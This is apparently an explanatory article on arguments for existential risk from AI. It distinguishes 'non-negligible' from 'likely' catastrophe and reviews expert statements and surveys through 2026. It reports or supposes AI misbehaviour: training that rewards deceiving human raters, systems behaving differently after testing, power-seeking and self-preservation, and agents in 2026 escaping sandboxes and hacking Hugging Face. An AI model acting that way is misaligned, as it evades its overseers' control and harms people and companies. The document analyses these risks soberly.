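# Weak and strong conclusions of arguments for existential risk from AI

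## What are the weak and the strong conclusions?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the first detailed and influential treatments of the idea, but for years it interested few people outside a small research community. It drew wider attention in 2023, after OpenAI released the model GPT-4 and prominent AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly of the danger.

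Arguments for existential risk from AI are used to support a weak conclusion and a strong one. The weak conclusion is that the danger is too large to neglect and that somebody should be working hard on it. The strong conclusion is that the catastrophe will probably happen. A person can easily accept the first and reject the second. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the arguments written for philosophers, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe a small, vocal group of pessimists who think extinction is the default outcome of advanced AI. Other theorists think catastrophe is unlikely but worth understanding and reducing, since even a small chance of disaster matters. Still others doubt that the risk reaches even that level. The three writers advise reading the arguments as attempts to make their conclusions plausible, not to prove them.

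### The basic argument

The argument behind both conclusions has many versions. In outline it goes like this:

1. Developers build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Some of those systems have goals that nobody intended.
3. Those systems can overpower humanity in pursuing their goals.
4. People fail to prevent this.

The AI in step 1 is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But the argument doesn't require AI that capable. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so a very large number of less capable systems might gain power by cooperating. They also note that people might hand power over to AI, as when a military gives it control of its drones.

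Step 2 tends to puzzle newcomers, because people design these systems. "Goal" here implies no feelings or consciousness. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky prefers the word "aim". A system aims at a state of the world if it makes choices and plans selected to reach that state, as the chess computer Deep Blue aimed at checkmate. Developers mostly don't write such aims in by hand. They train a system by trial and error, rewarding behavior that scores well, which can differ from the behavior they had in mind. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles collecting points instead of trying to win the race. Another learned to pick up shields against monsters and kept picking them up in places that had no monsters. Researchers call this kind of mismatch misalignment. It is harmless in a video game, but Karnofsky worries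 about training in which human judges rate a system's answers and sometimes get the rating wrong. A system that has learned to produce whatever the judge will believe scores as well as an honest one when the judge is right, and better when the judge is mistaken, so the training favors deception even though nobody intended it.

The standard explanation for why a system with some odd goal would try to overpower people is that money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI that proves theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants. As for step 4, companies and governments compete, some people will not take the danger seriously, and a system might behave well under testing and differently after release.

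These four steps can support a weak or a strong conclusion, depending on how likely each step is. If each step is only possible, the conclusion is that AI might destroy or permanently disempower humanity. If each step is very probable, the conclusion can be that AI will probably do so, but only if the probabilities are high enough that all four steps together are more likely than not.

Writers have drawn conclusions of quite different strengths from the argument. Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, ends a similar chain with the unqualified claim that if AI can disempower humanity by 2100 and tries to, it will. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigns a probability to each premise and arrives at a more than 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk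 case*, lays out the case in three steps and goes through the gaps she sees in it. She concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but does not see how anyone would come to think it "overwhelmingly likely". Her conclusion still allows a wide range of probabilities, including some that make catastrophe more likely than not.

It would also be a mistake to treat the outline as anyone's full reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical argument for "AGI ruin", meaning catastrophe from artificial general intelligence. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* replied that people who expect ruin reach that view by updating on many lines of evidence, not through a crisp deduction. So finding a flaw in one four-step version does not show how likely ruin is.

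### The two definitions

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides it into three endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilization from which survivors can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses control over its future, though people could still be numerous and materially prosperous. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, and a collapse would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild.

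The weak conclusion is that AI has a non-negligible probability of causing an existential catastrophe, and that this risk warrants serious work. The strong conclusion is that AI is more likely than not to cause such a catastrophe. "Weak" and "strong" describe how much each conclusion claims about the probability, not the quality of the arguments for it.

The weak conclusion is that the risk from AI is non-negligible and that we should not ignore it. People reject it by denying either part. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) complains that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he usually can't tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it is non-negligible.

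Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* leans toward the first kind of rejection. It grants that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility", but calls it unlikely and recommends that public debate stick to harms that are already real. This is consistent with denying the weak conclusion, which requires a non-negligible probability and not just a possibility. A critic in the discussion under Chappell's post rejects both parts separately. The critic puts the chance of superintelligence in the near future far below 1 percent, and argues that safety work would be a poor investment even at 1 percent, because the field already gets plenty of attention and money and because nobody can usefully study a technology that does not exist. Someone with a much higher estimate could also make the second objection.

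The strong conclusion, that the probability of catastrophe is above one half, entails the first part of the weak one, that the probability is not negligible. It does not entail the second part, that we should work on the problem. That also requires the premise that work can lower the probability without unacceptable sacrifices. A fatalist who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain and that no effort will change it accepts the strong conclusion but rejects the weak one.

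### Credence and p(doom)

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 25 percent in rain tomorrow thinks a dry day is three times as likely as a wet one. Weather forecasters can check such numbers by seeing whether it rains on about a quarter of the days they gave a 25 percent chance of rain, but nobody can check a credence in human extinction this way.

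P(doom) is AI researchers' informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for estimating it. Each figure reflects a personal judgment about how soon powerful AI will come, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope. People also define "doom" differently, with some counting only extinction and others including disempowerment. The figures cover different time periods too, and these often go unstated. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* calls the risk "absolutely real" but a long way off. On that view, p(doom) would presumably be much larger for the next two hundred years than for the next ten.

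With those warnings, here is how five credences relate to the two conclusions.

| Credence in catastrophe | Odds | Non-negligible? | Likely? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 to 1 against | Most would agree; some dispute it | No |
| 10% | 9 to 1 against | Yes | No |
| 25% | 3 to 1 against | Yes | No |
| 50% | Even | Yes | On the line |
| 90% | 9 to 1 in favor | Yes | Yes |

The bottom of the scale is imprecise because "non-negligible" has no agreed number. Chappell thinks even a 1 percent chance that within a decade we *develop* a technology humanity might not survive is enough to warrant urgent work, and the chance of actual catastrophe would be smaller than that.

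If the probability of catastrophe is between the low single digits and 50 percent, the risk is grave even though catastrophe is less likely than not. A regulator who learned that a new reactor had a 10 percent chance of melting down would refuse to license it, while still expecting that it would run without a meltdown. Similarly, someone with a p(doom) of 25 percent should answer "probably not" when asked whether AI will destroy humanity, but might still spend a whole career on the problem.

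A career may even do the most good when the outcome is uncertain. Karnofsky, in *Success without dignity*, thinks things "could really go lots of different ways" and that extra effort is most valuable in such a situation. That seems right as a rule of thumb, because extra work is less likely to change an outcome that is nearly settled.

### Conditional and unconditional claims

Much of the apparent disagreement about p(doom) comes from leaving out a condition. The claim "if developers build superintelligence with today's methods, catastrophe is likely" gives a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. The claim "catastrophe is likely" gives an unconditional probability, which has to allow for the chance that the assumption is false.

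Take a person who thinks there is an 80 percent chance of existential catastrophe this century if developers build superintelligence with today's methods, a 30 percent chance that they do build it that way this century, and a 2 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe if they don't. (The numbers are invented.) The unconditional probability is

0.80 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.254,

or about 25 percent. This person holds the strong conclusion about superintelligence built with today's methods, and only the probability part of the weak one about the actual century. Raise the 30 percent to 90, leave everything else alone, and the total comes to about 72 percent. Two people can therefore agree completely on how dangerous the technology would be and land on opposite sides of the strong conclusion, because they disagree about whether anyone will build it.

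Karnofsky argues in his post that disaster is likely, not just possible, and a footnote defines "likely" as "more than 50/50". But he assumes that powerful AI arrives through methods like today's, in a world much like today's, and that companies race ahead without specific countermeasures. He concedes that "there's an awful lot going on in those assumptions", and planned to relax the last one in later posts. Anyone who cites him as predicting probable catastrophe without mentioning these assumptions has left out the condition. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also a conditional, but with far fewer assumptions.

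### How "possible" and "likely" get confused

Grace and Young (2024) published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, and asked readers to vote on each argument. One reader commented there that the list was useful but did not separate "existential risk is possible" from "is likely". This reader had voted on whether catastrophe was likely, and so had often voted no. The reader then reached the argument from expert opinion, whose figure of 5 percent obviously could not show that catastrophe is likely.

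Grace and Young's ten arguments reach conclusions of very different strength. The word "risk" in the title doesn't distinguish between them, because a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and a 95 percent chance are both existential risks. One argument ends with "Therefore AI will dominate humans", while another concludes only that large impacts "generally raise the chance of large risks". The expert argument rests on median credences of 0.4 to 5 percent. A reader also can't combine several arguments that catastrophe may happen into a conclusion that it probably will, because, as Grace and Young warn, the ten often don't rest on independent evidence or describe independent scenarios.

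The first argument in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* stayed recognizably the same between June and August 2024, but its conclusion became stronger. In the June draft, a premise was that the goals of advanced AI systems "may tend to be bad", and the conclusion was that "there is some chance" of a future opposed to human welfare. By August, the premise was that humans *won't* work out how to give AI compatible goals, and the conclusion was that AIs *will* primarily control the future. The June draft was also clearer about the strength of the arguments. It included the objection that an argument about AI helping lone actors carry out catastrophic projects identifies an effect without giving its size. Another objection was that ignorance of how AI systems work does not show even a non-negligible risk to humanity as a whole. If so, that argument does not support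 even the weak conclusion.

Skeptics make the same mistake in the other direction. Chappell's critic compared today's excitement about AI with the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of Charles Babbage's planned computer. It took another century for anyone to build a general-purpose electronic one. The reply was that giving something a credible chance, above 1 percent, is very different from predicting it. Lovelace could have been 99 percent sure that progress would soon hit a hurdle and still have accepted a 1 percent chance that it wouldn't.

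The reader at AI Impacts thought the distinction "hugely important" for how people act. On one view, AI is a credible but unlikely threat that deserves hard work. On the other, it is a near certainty that calls for drastic measures soon. These two views leave out many of the probabilities in between. Someone who puts the risk at 40 percent holds neither view, and neither does someone at 60 percent, who accepts the strong conclusion but is far from certain of it.

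## How broad is the agreement that the risk deserves serious work?

The best-known evidence that experts accept the weak conclusion is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is close to the weak conclusion, but it covers only extinction and leaves out a permanent loss of control that people survive. It is also stronger, because a global priority means more than serious work by somebody.

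The sentence gives no probability, deadline or policy. Its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war reveals little about probability, because few people think either will probably wipe out humanity. People with a p(doom) of 2 percent and 90 percent could both sign it. The Center, a nonprofit, wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them, and leaving out the contentious parts helped it do so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the statement after staying away from an earlier open letter that called for a pause in AI development, which he said lacked technical nuance about the pause. Fortune (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement is hardly more nuanced but does drop the call for a pause.

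The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, staff verified signatures by email or personal contact. Meta's leaders did not sign. The list shows that many distinguished people hold this view, but it can't show what share of experts do, because nobody counted the people who read the statement and declined to sign.

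The signers did not agree on the size of the risk either. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and that Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The estimates may differ partly because things could go really badly without humans going extinct. Both are below one half, so by their own estimates these two signers accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one. However, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Hinton telling CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

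### The 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025 another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which does contain a policy. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both statements. Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who by 2025 was running Microsoft's AI division, signed the first and not the second, as Futurism's *Steves Unite* pointed out. It doesn't follow that these three had stopped worrying, and Amodei gave his 25 percent figure that same year. A person can think the risk is grave and still oppose a prohibition, perhaps because they expect a rival to build the thing anyway, or because they trust their own company to do it more carefully.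 (They may also have a business to protect.)

Signing the 2025 statement didn't commit anyone to a view about extinction. Its introduction mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security before extinction, so a person could sign out of concern for jobs alone. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signers including the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and two evangelical leaders. The signatures are good evidence that support is politically broad, but poor evidence of what AI experts think.

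There was even some disagreement about what people had signed. Russell described the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures, while the Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium in its newsletter. Russell's reading would bring the statement much closer to the weak conclusion, but it doesn't fit well with the word "prohibition".

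Some people who didn't sign up to a prohibition have still gone further than the 2023 sentence. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. This is a natural request for people who think the danger is serious and don't know whether it is likely. The signature from Meta is also a change from 2023. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint.

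### A survey of AI experts

Estimating what share of experts accept the weak conclusion requires asking people who did not volunteer their views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Field also contacted about 100 PhD students, about 20 people on LinkedIn, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which funded the work. About 10 percent, or 111 people, replied. Two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety.

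Respondents rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows seven of them, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
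| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
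| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The 77 percent in the first row looks like strong support for the weak conclusion and fits the much larger AI Impacts survey, in which most respondents wanted safety research to be given higher priority. But 43 percent agreed that the risks are overstated. The two shares add up to 120 percent, so if everyone rated both statements, at least 20 percent of respondents agreed with both. They could consistently think that the danger is real and that colleagues exaggerate it. By the same arithmetic, at least 19 percent agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Those people were presumably thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI.

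Agreeing with the first statement commits a respondent to little, because Field asked about "catastrophic" risks, not existential ones, and the statements specified no probability. An engineer who worries about AI-assisted attacks on the power grid but gives extinction no chance could agree. The 77 percent figure is therefore probably higher than the share of these experts who accept the weak conclusion. The last row is easier to interpret, and shows that very few respondents objected to safety work as such.

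Field found that respondents' answers tended to form two patterns. People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving system. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. In the opposing view, AI as an uncontrollable agent, advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and researchers should be concerned. The two views also went with different preferences about when AGI should be built. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning systems off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it built rated it 1.8.

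These two clusters group opinions, not respondents. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, a fairly loose connection, and doesn't report how many people held either view. Many respondents agreed that the risks are both concerning and overstated, so a good number probably didn't fully hold either view.

The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence", which is the idea that things like money and computing power help with almost any goal. (Field's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, but in the results that figure is for people who knew it at least fairly well.) "Scalable oversight" means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term well, 15 percent thought we can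 always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them. Unfamiliarity could be part of the explanation, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only -0.23. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample also included safety researchers, who tend to both know the vocabulary and worry about the risks, so including them would produce some correlation. Field's experiment is more informative. Each respondent rated the statements again after reading one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely moved, and the differences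 were not statistically significant. A few minutes of reading is no substitute for knowing a literature, but one would expect opinions to move a bit more if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle.

The sample has limits, most of which Field acknowledges. Of the 1,090 people who received the email, about 85 agreed with the statement about concern, and nobody knows what the roughly 90 percent who didn't answer think. People who care about AI safety may have been more eager to respond, or skeptics may have been more eager to object. The averages for safety researchers come from about ten people at most, and only 87 respondents reached the final third of the questionnaire. The answers are also aging quickly. AI systems have advanced since then, and it would be surprising if 42 percent of experts still thought AGI too distant to worry about.

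### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a post on X explaining his resignation, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed all three posts.

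Coxon reports that other people believe something could happen. Hubinger gives a minimum and no maximum, but someone who thought extinction more likely than not would be unlikely to describe the chance as "more than 10 percent". Both claims support the weak conclusion but fall well short of the strong one. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, made a stronger but conditional claim. He expects humanity to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says that most people "could" die in that case.

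Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, including Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic that February, but this time X counted more than 170 million views of the post, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Most journalists kept the word "could" but were less careful with the numbers and dates. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* turned Hubinger's minimum into a point estimate, and the summary below it changed his deadline from "within the next decade" to "this decade". If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, only 3 or 4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of the decade. The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, made the opposite error by attributing to Coxon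 a date that fits Hubinger's estimate. Coxon had written about the end of the decade and was not a safety researcher.

Scribner wrote cautiously that the researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction, which could mean almost nothing, since one in a billion is also non-zero. But in the same article, under a heading about how AI would kill everyone, Scribner placed a chart of experts' estimates of *catastrophic harm* by 2030, with figures as high as 21.5 percent. Catastrophic harm is a much wider category than extinction, and a hurried reader could easily have missed the difference.

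Without a number, people had trouble knowing what to do with the warning. When Huo discussed it on NPR (*Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, 2026), host Sacha Pfeiffer called Coxon's line "jaw-dropping" and said it was hard to understand how seriously to take it. But people can also interpret a number differently. Axios explained that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while ordinary people hear a safety alarm, since they would never board a plane with a one in ten chance of disaster. The ordinary reaction seems fair, because if 10 percent is somebody's honest best estimate, it matters little to the passengers whether it came from crash data or from ignorance.

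Skeptics sometimes answered a claim that Coxon had not made. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought the posts were informative about what people at the two companies think. But *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) rebuts the prediction that AI *will* kill everyone by 2030. Hubinger could agree that it probably won't. To contradict the claim that AI *could* kill everyone, Marcus would need to show that the chance is negligible. He does seem to believe that it is, at least for 2030, since he calls such scenarios absurd fantasies.

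It is unclear how many people inside the companies share Coxon's view. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the blog Interconnects, thinks many do but isn't sure they are a majority. Critics suspect that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations. That suspicion is reasonable for executives who kept their shares, but it explains Coxon poorly, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

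### Those who reject the weak conclusion

Yann LeCun is the most prominent expert who rejects the weak conclusion. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs. In an autumn 2026 interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he is not worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity. He also had "zero concerns" about that summer's rogue AI incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called such incidents "totally preventable", saying that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

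LeCun made a more general case in Seoul on October 12, when he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that today's systems are not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He thinks they mostly reproduce knowledge that people already have, except in mathematics and software. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

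LeCun is surely right that better sandboxes would have prevented a good deal. But as Huo described the logs of the Hugging Face attack, the agents understood they were doing things people didn't want and did them anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only did as asked. Preventable failures can also recur if nobody acts to prevent them. Gradual progress would help a lot, because people could correct mistakes while they are small, but it would not rule out a slow handover, in which people delegate one decision after another to AI until they can no longer take them back. Jets are safe because regulators and manufacturers have worked on their safety for decades, so in comparing AI to jets, LeCun seems to grant that AI needs serious safety work. But he denies that the chance of an existential catastrophe is more than negligible. Scribner quotes him calling it "a lot less likely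 than a nuclear Holocaust".

LeCun also thinks the warnings themselves do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. In NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*, he accuses Amodei of "hyping the dangers" so that governments will outlaw freely downloadable models and leave Anthropic in control. Amodei had already said in July 2026 that Anthropic has never advocated such a ban. Even if LeCun were right about the motive, that would be a reason to distrust Amodei's estimate of the risk, but it wouldn't be evidence that the risk is low.

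The Los Angeles Times reported that other optimists appeal to history. They argue that the disasters people predicted from nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug were mostly avoided because governments and companies adapted. Y2K is an odd example, since programmers spent years fixing the bug before the deadline. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection, that nobody has a sound basis for putting any probability on extinction.

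Someone can reject the weak conclusion and still support safety research. Lambert considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, partly because he expects human decisions and limited resources to keep AI from speeding up AI research as much as the companies think it will. But he takes seriously the chance of AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure, thinks the companies monitor their models too loosely, and wants them to be more open so that outside scientists can help. Someone worried about extinction would ask for much of the same work. Lambert fears that September's uproar pushed people toward the extremes and left only "a very narrow path" for those who believe in the risks of AI but don't expect it to kill everyone.

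## How far apart are AI safety researchers' estimates?

Nearly everyone who works on AI safety accepts the weak conclusion, since few people would spend a career on a danger they thought negligible. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* reports that their probabilities for AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, range from under 1 percent to over 99 percent. Two people with extreme views are enough to produce that range, so finding out how common the strong conclusion is among these researchers requires knowing how many of them hold each view in between.

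### The 2026 Summit survey

The most recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in existential risk and AI safety. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organizers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

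The median of the 59 answers was 25 percent, so at least half of the respondents answered 25 percent or less. The mean was higher, at 34.1 percent, because a few very high answers can raise the mean without changing the median. Nine respondents, or 15 percent, answered 70 percent or more, and without them the mean would be below 28 percent. The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical attendee thinks, while the mean is the estimate an outsider would reach by giving every attendee's answer equal weight.

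Respondents' answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 24.2 percentage points. Answers in the twenties were the most common, and a second, smaller cluster began at 50 percent.

The organizers did not report how many people answered above 50 percent, but their other figures imply that it was between 9 and 15 of the 59 respondents, or 15 to 25 percent. Nine answered 70 percent or more, and the middle half of the answers ended at 50 percent, so no more than about a quarter can have been higher. The strong conclusion, that such a catastrophe is more likely than not, is therefore a minority view even at a meeting of people who work on existential risk. An unknown number answered exactly 50 percent. Nobody answered below 5 percent, which very few people would call negligible.

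The minority may be smaller than that, because the question doesn't mention AI. Respondents could also count nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and one wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Most attendees were presumably thinking mainly of AI, but a consistent person's estimate for AI alone could not be higher than their answer to the broader question.

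The risk estimates were only weakly related to when respondents expected powerful AI. The organizers also asked for the year by which respondents saw a 50 percent chance of AGI, defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. About 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates goes along with the variation in dates, a share found by squaring the correlation. With 59 people, a correlation this weak just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

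Timelines may still matter in general. Nobody in this group expected AGI after 2045, so the survey can't show how much timing contributes to disagreement between them and a skeptic who expects it in 2150. But two attendees who both expected AGI around 2033 could easily disagree about whether humanity would survive it.

### Who was at the Summit

Several readers objected when the organizers described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers of the field. One commenter wrote that the Summit selects heavily for people who share the outlook of effective altruism and a couple of its offices. He thought this group represents perhaps 30 percent of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organizer replied that an event about existential risk does select for people who believe in it, but thought the attendees' views still varied widely.

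Another commenter named five camps outside that circle: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky cofounded; the Pause AI movement; academic machine learning researchers; people who study social and political risks from AI; and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. A third commenter pointed out that people who worry about present-day AI but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

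More guests from MIRI or Pause AI would probably have raised the figures, and more academics or ethicists would probably have lowered them, so the gaps in the guest list don't establish whether 25 percent is too high or too low for the field as a whole. They do suggest that the field disagrees more than the middle range of 14 to 50 percent implies.

### Bensinger's survey of 2021

An older survey shows how much one organization can matter. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risk from AI. They included researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, along with people who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people (38 percent) replied.

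Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been, for each of two reasons. The first was that humanity did not do enough technical safety research. The second was, roughly, misalignment: that AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Neither question had a time limit. The median answers were 20 and 30 percent, and the means about 30 and 40. The answers to the second question differed sharply by employer:

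| Respondents | Number | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| No employer given | 17 | 35% | 45% |
| All other organizations | 22 | 26% | 28% |
| Everyone | 44 | 30% | 40% |

The difference of about 50 points between the means is hard to attribute to chance, even with only five people in the MIRI group. Some of the 17 who named no employer may also have worked there. Working at MIRI may persuade people that catastrophe is likely, or people who already think so may apply there. Without the five, the overall mean would have been about 35 percent.

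Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organizations in August 2020, only one of whom is known to have worked at MIRI. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 percent. The near absence of MIRI can't fully explain this lower figure, because Bensinger's respondents from other organizations had a median of 26 percent.

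In 2017, after discussing it with a researcher outside MIRI, Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10 percent chance to an outcome very close to the one in his first question. When he asked in 2021, 11 of 19 (58 percent) did, and he published the failed prediction with the results. Some opinions may have changed in those four years, but he seems to have overestimated how many of these researchers were worried, even though he was an insider who talked to them regularly.

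Many respondents added that their numbers were unstable, or that they might give different ones after more thought. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, asked readers not to cite the survey as "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI", because the figures were fragile and depended heavily on who had replied.

The same caution applies to comparing the 2021 median of 30 percent with the 2026 median of 25 percent. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the similar medians don't show that estimates stayed stable through five years of rapid progress in AI. The 2021 question covered any drastic loss of value from AI at any time, while the 2026 question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Both surveys found similarly wide disagreement, with the 2021 answers also ranging from about 1 percent to the high nineties.

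### Estimates by name

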